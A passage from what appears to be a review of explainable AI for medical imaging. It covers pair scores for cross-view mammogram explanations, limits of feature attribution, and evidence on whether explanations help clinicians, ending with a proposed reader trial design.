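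This problem is more serious for some features than for others. A technician can leave a tag off one image, so erasing a single tag produces a pair that could really occur. A real lump is also sometimes visible in only one view, but often because dense tissue hides it in the other, so covering the lump with similar tissue would be more realistic than erasing it. An all-black image, which Moeller and colleagues use as their reference for photographs, doesn't resemble any mammogram. Natural edits are easier to make in text, as when they swap captions.

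### Masking one image or both

In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) explained models that rate how well two garments go together or how similar two animals are. To make a heatmap of one image, they masked parts of it and recorded the change in the rating. They tried this both with the other image intact and with parts of it masked too.

They warn that masking both images can give conflicting results. Suppose two garments match if both have a special button or neither does. Masking the button in one image lowers the similarity, but masking it in both keeps the similarity high.

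Pair scores can resolve this conflict. Let the similarity be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Adding either button alone lowers the similarity by 1, and then adding the other raises it by 1, so each button has a Shapley value of zero and disappears from the heatmap. The four-run contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, which captures the interaction that a joint explanation is supposed to measure.

In practice, masking one image usually worked better than masking both. Plummer and colleagues compared the two approaches with three masking methods on two datasets, using a deletion and an insertion test for each. Masking one image did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, including all six on garments. On animals, masking both did better in four of six, and no difference was larger than 1.1 points.

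The tests also favoured masking one image, because they inserted and deleted pixels in only one. Plummer and colleagues used far fewer masks for the second image than for the first to save computation, and they made heatmaps rather than pair scores. Their result is a good reason to be careful when masking both images, but it doesn't show that pair scores fail.

Another of their tests replaced a feature instead of hiding it. A model gave a white dress and black leggings a compatibility score of 0.16, and their method ranked "white" as the dress's most important attribute for the match. When they recoloured the dress, the score rose for black, the colour of the leggings, and fell for every other new colour.

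Plummer and colleagues present this as causal evidence, and it supports the input claim for this pair of garments. Recolouring the dress also avoids impossible inputs, since a dress can be any colour whatever the leggings look like. The exception for black suggests that the model may compare the garments' colours. Testing that would have required recolouring the leggings too and checking whether the preferred dress colour changed with them.

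Most attributes are harder to edit than colour. To remove stripes, for example, Plummer and colleagues substituted an image that was similar in other respects but had no stripes. Removing the attribute that their method chose lowered the similarity by 11.8% for garments and 24.1% for animals, compared with 6.3% and 8.5% for a random attribute. They averaged over several substitute images because each may differ in other ways, but substitution is still weaker causal evidence than changing only one colour.

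### What the impossibility theorems cover

Even when the edits are perfectly realistic, a correct score can mislead someone who uses it to predict the effect of a different change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on reference inputs. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular version of Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

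The theorem concerns how the output responds when one feature changes within a chosen range around its actual value. Take any two possible responses, such as rising and falling. A test that uses only the scores must satisfy:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of correctly identifying each kind of response. Random guessing reaches the bound, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof requires models flexible enough to behave differently outside the range, and at least some reference values outside it. Neural networks and common references usually meet these conditions.

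When a model has only one feature, a complete method's score gives the effect of replacing that feature with its reference value, but it doesn't show the effect of a smaller change. Suppose the feature x is 1 and its reference value is 0. One model outputs x, and another outputs 2x, capped at 1. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1 as x does, so a complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But lowering x to 0.9 reduces the first model's output by 0.1 and doesn't change the second's.

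Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did no better on the three image datasets. But the features in those datasets were single pixels, which seldom matter much on their own, so the image results are weaker evidence about larger regions such as a hospital tag.

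The theorem does not directly cover pair scores. Its general version allows several features to change, but it still uses one score per feature and assumes that, near the input, the output is a sum of separate effects. Pair scores can nevertheless have the same weakness. Suppose the output of each one-feature model is multiplied by a second input b, which is 1 with a reference of 0. The four-run contrast and Integrated Jacobians both give the pair a score of 1 in either model, but lowering x to 0.9 still changes the output of only one model. This example is not a general theorem, but it rules out a guarantee that pair scores show how the output responds to such a change. Moeller and colleagues themselves cite the theorem as a reason for caution about counterfactual conclusions.

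Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. In one example, they ask whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark on an image, meaning that changing those pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such a reaction more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The four-run contrast follows the same principle with far fewer runs, but it is exact only for the replacement it makes.

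*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information, equally good models may rely on different ones. No complete ranking of the features can then be both faithful to each model and stable across models.

The proof is about single features, but the tag example shows how the same thing can happen with pairs. Suppose tags and lesions always appear together in the training data. A model that puts 0.9 on the lesions and 0.1 on the tags would fit those data just as well as the original. Correct pair scores would attribute the prediction mainly to the tags in one model and to the lesions in the other. The scores describe a particular trained model, so retraining could change them even if the disease and the data stayed the same.

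### A causal graph inside a mammography model

Some researchers instead build causal assumptions into the model. *Rethinking Multi-view Mammogram Representation Learning via Counterfactual Reasoning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Theorem* (Wang, Wei and Li, MICCAI 2025) presents MammoCRKAN, a model that classifies a breast as normal, benign or malignant from its CC and MLO images.

Wang and colleagues start from the concern that one view can mislead a model about the other. Armpit tissue in the MLO view may interfere with the CC view, for example. Their causal graph has four variables: the tumour, the background, the information shared between the views, and the prediction. The tumour affects the prediction directly and also through the shared information, which the background contaminates. They want to strengthen what they call the total direct effect:

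P(malignant | tumour and background) − P(malignant | background with the tumour masked)

This difference would measure the input claim for a tumour. Computing it requires masking the tumour, though, and nobody knows where the tumour is in a new image. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the subtraction with an addition, where ψ is a weight:

P(malignant | tumour and background) + ψ·P(malignant | tumour with the background masked)

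The two formulas measure different things. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 with the tumour, 0.8 without it, and 0.3 for the tumour alone. Removing the tumour doesn't change the prediction, so the original effect is 0. With ψ = 1, the replacement is 1.1.

In the actual model, the added term comes from a second network that reads the most strongly weighted patches of each view, which may not contain the tumour. The model also adds each CC patch to an MLO patch according to the order in which it selected them, so the two patches may show different tissue.

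As a classifier, MammoCRKAN does well. The table compares its AUC with that of the best of the eight earlier models that Wang and colleagues tested on each dataset:

| Dataset | MammoCRKAN | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| INbreast | 81.10 | 78.18 |
| VinDr-Mammo | 84.71 | 84.65 |
| CBIS-DDSM | 94.97 | 92.84 |
| CMMD | 78.30 | 74.37 |

Adding the new components one at a time raised the AUC from 84.37 to 94.97 on CBIS-DDSM and from 70.92 to 78.30 on CMMD. These results show that the components help but don't test whether the causal graph is correct. A second network that processes suspicious patches in more detail could improve accuracy even if the graph were wrong. MammoCRKAN also produces no pair scores, so it cannot show which regions of the two views affected a particular prediction.

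### Editing X-rays realistically

The most direct test of a causal explanation changes the evidence in a realistic way and checks whether the answer changes. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, did this for six models that answer questions about images. They asked whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, using images on which experts had drawn boxes around the findings. They then edited the images with RadEdit, an image generator for chest X-rays, and kept only the cases that passed three checks:

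1. The model answered correctly on the original image.
2. Its answer flipped when RadEdit removed the finding inside the box.
3. Its answer stayed the same when RadEdit edited the area outside the box.

In these cases, the input claim is true of the region inside the box. Only about 1.4–20% of the questions passed, depending on the model and the dataset. For instance, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly when asked for a direct yes or no, but only 3% passed all three checks.

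A failed check doesn't prove that the model used irrelevant evidence. If a disease leaves signs both inside and outside the box and either is enough for the model to predict it, removing one doesn't change the prediction, as under an OR rule. Xiong and colleagues also note that their checks may exclude findings that depend on the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

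They used the remaining cases to test 11 existing attribution methods and a new one, MedFocus. MedFocus blacks out each of 11 anatomical regions and four left–right pairs in turn, then selects the region or pair whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's answer. For some of the methods, the table gives the overlap between the selected region and the experts' box, measured as the area they share as a percentage of the area they cover together.

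| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Masking one patch at a time | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

The existing methods often missed evidence that demonstrably affected the answer. Gradient-weighted attention looks better than it is because it highlighted almost the entire image. The fixed threshold for turning heatmaps into boxes caused part of the problem. Tuning it doubled integrated gradients' average overlap from 13.2 to 26.4, still well below MedFocus's 37.9. The low result for LRP may not apply to AttnLRP or CP-LRP, since Xiong and colleagues used a version that passes back attention-based scores.

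Realistic edits were not always more useful than black boxes. MedFocus's average overlap fell from 37.9 to 32.3 when it used RadEdit's realistic edits instead. Black boxes may be better for locating evidence because they remove it completely, even though the resulting image is unrealistic.

The benchmark uses single images and includes no pair scores, but MedFocus already makes most of the measurements needed to calculate them. It masks the left lung, the right lung and both together. Adding the drops for each lung and subtracting the drop for both gives the four-run contrast. Xiong and colleagues set negative drops to zero and select only the largest, so they would have to keep the raw values to calculate pair scores.

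According to Xiong and colleagues, chest X-rays are the only medical images with both boxes drawn by experts and a public editor of this kind. For pairs of mammograms, the lesions that Manigrasso and colleagues pasted in may be the closest substitute.

The three checks also exclude shortcuts like the one in the tag example. Removing the lesions would lower that model's output by only 0.1, which would probably not change its answer. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method finds medical evidence that a model uses, not whether it reveals that a model relies on tags.

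### Causability

A correct explanation can still leave its reader with the wrong idea of what caused a prediction. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "causability", by analogy with usability, for how well an explanation gives its user a causal understanding. Causability depends on the reader as well as the explanation.

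Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) proposed the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* describes the scale as measuring how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily an explanation helps users understand cause and effect. It adds that this may not be enough for medical decisions, which can also depend on how a model reacts to a change and why.

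Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, wants medical experts to be able to ask a system "what-if" questions. Pair scores work well for some of these questions. In the tag example, they correctly show that the output would fall from 1 to 0.1 if the tag were missing from one image.

A selective display could mislead the same doctor. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* warns that explanations made after the fact can feed confirmation bias, and that someone could misuse them to attribute a decision to an acceptable but irrelevant feature. Suppose a display for the tag model drew a line between the two lesions and left out the tags. The line would represent a correct pair score of 0.1, but a radiologist could easily conclude that the model reached its answer by comparing the lesions.

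## Do joint explanations help the people who use them?

A joint explanation helps if it makes people better at deciding which of a model's predictions to accept. Neither faithfulness nor causability guarantees this, since people can understand what caused a prediction and still misjudge whether it is right. No study found so far has tested pair scores on clinicians. The closest evidence, which is less encouraging than it first looks, comes from people who identified birds using matched image patches.

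### What a fair test has to hold constant

Suppose radiologists read mammograms more accurately after their hospital starts using a model that draws lines between the CC and MLO images. The improvement could come from the model's predictions or from its highlighting of suspicious regions, neither of which requires a joint explanation. To isolate the effect of the lines, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same images, predictions and highlighted regions, but no lines.

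The test also needs plenty of wrong predictions. An explanation that made every prediction more convincing would improve decisions when the model was right and harm them when it was wrong. The harm may not show up in overall accuracy, so researchers should also report how often people accept right predictions and how often they reject wrong ones.

### Matched patches on birds and everyday objects

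Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, came close to this design. They built two classifiers that label a photograph by comparing it with training photographs. Each classifier takes the 50 most similar training images, re-ranks them using the five best-matching pairs of patches, and chooses the most common label among the top 20. CHM-Corr finds a counterpart for each patch and then measures how similar the two are, while EMD-Corr measures the similarity of every pair of patches and then looks for the best overall matching.

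The explanation shows up to five training images with the predicted label and draws boxes around the matched patches. Because the classifiers rank images by these matches, the boxes show part of the computation. But they link a photograph to training examples, not to a second view of the same subject. A radiologist comparing two projections of one breast has a different task, so the results may not apply.

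Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay people online, about 60 for each type of explanation on each dataset. Each person looked at 30 photographs and judged whether the classifier's label was right. Half of the labels were wrong, so guessing would give 50%. One dataset contained 200 species of birds, and the other, ImageNet, contained familiar objects and animals. Some groups saw the training images with the boxes hidden. The table gives the average accuracy of each group:

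| What users saw | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.50% | 81.56% |
| Similar images chosen without patch matching | 64.75% | 75.76% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 64.12% | 77.72% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 67.64% | 78.87% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 65.72% | 77.56% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 69.72% | 77.23% |

On birds, the boxes raised accuracy by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 points for CHM-Corr, and both gains were statistically significant. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and the people who saw no explanation did best. Most people can recognise the objects in ImageNet without help, so an explanation has less to add. However, the group without explanations judged a different classifier's labels on different photographs, so its better result doesn't prove that explanations did harm. The comparison between hidden and visible boxes is more reliable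 because the classifier is the same.

In preliminary tests, nine or more pairs of patches per image made the display too dense to interpret, while three pairs gave users too little information. A readable display of the pair scores for two mammograms would therefore have to leave out nearly all of them.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

On birds, CHM-Corr users rejected more of the wrong labels than people who saw no explanation (53.45% versus 41.22%), but they accepted fewer of the right ones (85.99% versus 89.87%).

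Those two groups judged different classifiers, but the trade-off also appears when the classifier is the same. Since half of the labels were wrong, the share of wrong labels a group rejected equals its accuracy plus its overall rejection rate minus 50%. For CHM-Corr with the boxes hidden, this is 65.72 + 23.06 − 50 = 38.78%. The table gives this share for both classifiers, along with two further calculations that the next paragraphs explain.

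| What users saw (birds) | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | d′ | Accuracy at the classifier's real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 35.4% | 92.9% | 1.09 | 84.2% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 50.3% | 84.9% | 1.04 | 79.7% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 38.8% | 92.7% | 1.17 | 83.6% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 53.5% | 86.0% | 1.17 | 80.5% |

People can reject more wrong labels because they have become better at spotting them or because they have become more suspicious of all labels. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these possibilities with a quantity called d′ (d-prime):

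d′ = z(share of wrong labels rejected) − z(share of right labels rejected)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right labels from wrong ones, regardless of how readily they reject labels. For CHM-Corr, d′ is −0.28 + 1.45 = 1.17 with the boxes hidden and 0.09 + 1.08 = 1.17 with them visible. For EMD-Corr, d′ is slightly lower with the boxes visible.

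By this measure, the boxes made people more suspicious of the labels but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The added suspicion helped because half of the labels were wrong, while people who saw no boxes rejected only 21–23% of all labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that some boxes lowered people's confidence in the label by marking background or uninformative patches. The calculation uses group averages and assumes that doubts about right and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width, so it would need checking against each person's answers.

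Outside the experiment, the classifiers were wrong on about 15–17% of the bird photographs. If people rejected right and wrong labels at the same rates as in the experiment, the boxes would lower their accuracy by three to five points. The boxes would neither raise nor lower accuracy if the classifier were wrong about a third of the time. Accepting every label would give an accuracy of 83.3% for CHM-Corr and 85.0% for EMD-Corr, more than people achieved with the boxes. In practice, people might become less suspicious as they noticed that the classifier was usually right.

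Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. In cancer screening, missing a tumour is usually worse than recalling a healthy patient, so being more suspicious of a "no cancer" prediction could be worth the false alarms. A written warning might have the same effect, but nobody compared the boxes with one.

Nguyen and colleagues also considered letting the classifier handle the photographs it is confident about and having people judge the rest. On birds, this arrangement reached 86.25% accuracy with CHM-Corr, slightly better than the 85.48% CHM-Corr reached alone. It reached 87.45% with the ordinary classifier, whose users saw no explanation.

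### Letting users choose the patches

Perhaps people would do better if they could test the matches themselves. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let participants choose the patches of a bird image that CHM-Corr should compare, then see its new label and matches. Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the original label was right.

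Accuracy was 72.68% with fixed explanations and 73.57% with interactive ones, but the difference was not significant. Interaction did not help people catch mistakes either. They judged 60.13% of the wrong labels correctly with fixed explanations and 59.39% with interactive ones.

People's judgments of the classifier's label depended on how it responded when they changed the patches. When the label stayed the same, they judged it correctly 90.80% of the time if it was right, but 52.55% of the time if it was wrong. An unchanged label reassured them in both cases. When the label changed from a wrong one to the right one, they correctly rejected the original label 65.43% of the time.

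Both groups saw matched patches, so the study can't show whether the matches helped. It does suggest that "what-if" questions may not be enough to make an explanation useful. The photographs may have left little room for improvement, because the birds were mostly large and centred, and the patches the classifier selected were often good enough.

### Feeling helped and being helped

Instead of asking people to judge a prediction, researchers can ask them to guess it. If an explanation shows how a model works, people should become better at this. Plummer and colleagues showed people three images and asked which of two the model had rated as the better match for the third. Different groups saw different explanations, and everyone said whether they had found theirs helpful. The table shows some of the results:

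| Explanation | Fashion: accuracy | Fashion: found it helpful | Animals: accuracy | Animals: found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Random heatmaps | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Real heatmaps | 56.7% | 100.0% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| An attribute, such as "golden" | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Real heatmaps and an attribute | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

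On fashion images, accuracy fell by 9.3 points with real heatmaps, although every user called them helpful. Combining heatmaps with an attribute gave the highest accuracy, but only 55.6% of users found the combination helpful. On animal images, accuracy was higher with real heatmaps.

These figures come from a very small study. Fifty-nine people answered ten questions each, and each type of question received between one and four responses. If the 590 answers were split evenly between the seven versions of the study and the two datasets, each accuracy figure is based on about 42 answers. The standard error of a difference between two groups is then over ten points, so the fall on fashion and the rise on animals could both be due to chance. The study is better evidence that people can feel helped when their guesses don't improve than that heatmaps make their guesses worse.

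Plummer and colleagues suspect that people misunderstood why the model had highlighted certain regions. Pair scores might prevent some of this confusion, since a heatmap over a necklace doesn't show which part of a ring the model matched with the necklace. In Delaunay's experiment, the signs of word pairs helped one language model predict another's decisions, but no humans took that test.

Face matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same face, would be another natural test. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) defines a good explanation of a match as a separate heatmap on each face, showing the regions that the system treats as similar. The viewer must still work out which regions on one face match which regions on the other. We found no test of whether face-matching explanations help people.

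Doctors can also approve of explanations that don't protect them from errors. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians rated a box around the finding combined with a written report above the other explanations, including for clarity and completeness. Yet across all the explanations, 50% of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

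### Separating the AI from its explanation

Predictions can strongly affect doctors even without an explanation. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormal cases when they had no AI. When the AI wrongly reported that nothing was abnormal, they missed 20.7–33.0%. An explanation meant to protect doctors from wrong predictions has to overcome an effect of this size.

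Many studies introduce the prediction and the explanation together. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), six radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 500 mammograms with and without AI. Half started with AI and half without, and they waited a month before switching. The AI provided a category, a confidence score, and boxes and outlines around suspected lesions. With AI, the junior radiologists' average macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight, rose from 36.47% to 52.51%.

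The AI scored 52.94% on its own, so the juniors could have got nearly the same result by copying its categories. The mid-level radiologists reached 56.43%, which copying alone cannot explain. Every assisted reading included the boxes and outlines, so the study can't show whether these helped.

The order of the readings can also make explanations appear to help. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but a second look at the same images could have improved it even without the heatmaps.

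Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. They asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of skin lesions with an AI's prediction, then to diagnose the same images again with highlighted regions and written reasons added. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The overall gain was statistically significant, but the explanations always came in the second round, so practice could account for some or all of it.

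A study with three conditions can measure the effect of a prediction and the added effect of its explanation. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six ophthalmologists to look for diabetic eye disease without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus boxes around the evidence. Predictions with boxes improved accuracy on difficult cases and shortened reading times. But three of the six ophthalmologists also co-wrote the study, so an independent group should repeat it.

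*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which used text. It randomly assigned 4,302 lay people to classify radiology reports with no AI, with a prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Explanations improved their performance. But a lay person deciding whether a report describes something abnormal has a very different task from a radiologist comparing two images.

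The most relevant experiment for mammography was less favourable. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists the CC and MLO images side by side. One group saw only an AI suggestion, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a list of case attributes, such as the shape and margin of a mass. Eight of the 30 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Including a second experiment on attitudes to AI, the study covered 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. The radiologists tended to follow both right and wrong suggestions, and the explanations did little to change this.

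Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested whether a heatmap that looks reasonable protects radiologists from a wrong suggestion. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps, so the experiment didn't test any attribution method. They point out that an explanation can even add to the problem, because it may make a suggestion seem better founded than it is. Lines between two views could have the same effect.

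### When clinicians think a heatmap is misplaced

Heatmaps would offer some protection if doctors became more cautious whenever the highlighted region looked wrong. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this. Eight radiologists read 300 cases, first alone and then, more than two weeks later, with an AI that gave them a probability of cancer, three suggested BI-RADS categories and a heatmap. They also rated how well the heatmap covered the relevant region.

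Average sensitivity rose from 67.9% to 74.0% with AI, while specificity barely changed. Nobody read the cases with AI but without heatmaps, so the heatmaps may have contributed nothing. The radiologists also had to describe each lesion's features before they saw the AI's output, and this step alone could have improved their second reading.

Zhong and colleagues state that all the changes occurred in cases where the radiologists thought the heatmap covered relevant regions, and infer that they used the AI selectively. But their supplement reports a few changed grades in cases with poorly rated heatmaps. It also describes four cases in which the radiologists changed 14 diagnoses to match the AI's, even though all eight thought the heatmap focused on the wrong region. In one of these cases, all four junior radiologists switched from benign to malignant.

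The AI was right in all four cases, so following it helped. But the radiologists accepted its prediction while rejecting the evidence shown for it, and doing the same would cause harm when the AI was wrong.

In other cases they were more cautious, with mixed results. For one malignant lesion, which the AI classified correctly, seven of the eight thought the heatmap was misplaced, and seven kept their wrong diagnosis of benign. For another lesion, which the AI wrongly called malignant, six thought the heatmap was misplaced and six correctly kept their diagnosis of benign, but the other two switched to malignant. Zhong and colleagues selected these cases as examples, so we can't tell from them how often each response occurs.

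When a heatmap highlights the wrong region, it is hard for a doctor to tell whether the prediction or the heatmap is wrong. Jin and colleagues found that even a large mismatch between the heatmap and the relevant region did not reliably indicate a wrong prediction. A joint explanation that draws a line between two unrelated regions would create the same problem.

### A trial that would answer the question

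No study found so far compares cross-view with single-view explanations for clinicians. The explanations that current mammography models offer would not be enough for such a trial, because none gives a score for each pair of regions. Researchers would first need a fusion model and a method whose pair scores had passed tests of faithfulness on it. They could then show radiologists the model's predictions in four ways:

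| Display | Prediction | Heatmap on each view | Lines between views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Yes | No | None |
| Heatmaps | Yes | Yes | None |
| True lines | Yes | Yes | The strongest cross-view pairs |
| Shuffled lines | Yes | Yes | The same number, between the wrong regions |

Comparing heatmaps that have true lines with the same heatmaps without lines would measure the benefit of pairing. Shuffled lines would show whether any lines, even wrong ones, make radiologists more suspicious, as the boxes seem to have done with bird images. The researchers should warn every participant that some explanations may be misleading, much as Djoumessi and colleagues warned their readers that boxes might contain healthy tissue.

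Each radiologist should read each case only once, with a randomly assigned display, so that nobody benefits from a second look. Both views should be visible together. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* notes that showing images one at a time differs from clinical practice, where the reader looks at all of them before deciding. Showing the views separately would be an especially serious flaw in a test of whether people can use a connection between them.

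The cases should include cancers that appear in only one view, because a display of cross-view pairs may draw attention away from them. They should also include wrong predictions where the model linked spots at very different depths, since a radiologist could use the line between them to catch the mistake. Other wrong predictions should link a harmless spot to normal tissue at the same depth, because that line would look convincing and might do harm.

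The main results should be the share of wrong predictions that radiologists reject and the share of correct ones they accept. From these, the researchers could calculate d′ and the expected accuracy at the error rate of ordinary screening. They should also record reading times and ask radiologists which display they prefer, but not treat that preference as evidence that the display helps them.

Such a trial would be large but feasible. If radiologists reject 40% of wrong predictions with heatmaps and 50% with true lines, detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 385 decisions on wrong predictions for each display, assuming the decisions are independent. Twenty-four radiologists could make these decisions by reading 320 cases each, 80 per display, if the model was wrong on a fifth of them. The ultrasound and mammography studies had similar numbers of cases per reader, 300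 and 500.

The actual number would be higher, because decisions by the same radiologist or about the same case tend to be similar. *OncoVision* (2025), which tested an AI system for mammography, accounted for this with a statistical model that treats both radiologists and cases as random samples. The paper also calls for trials at several hospitals, because a benefit found with one group of radiologists and one set of images may not appear elsewhere.
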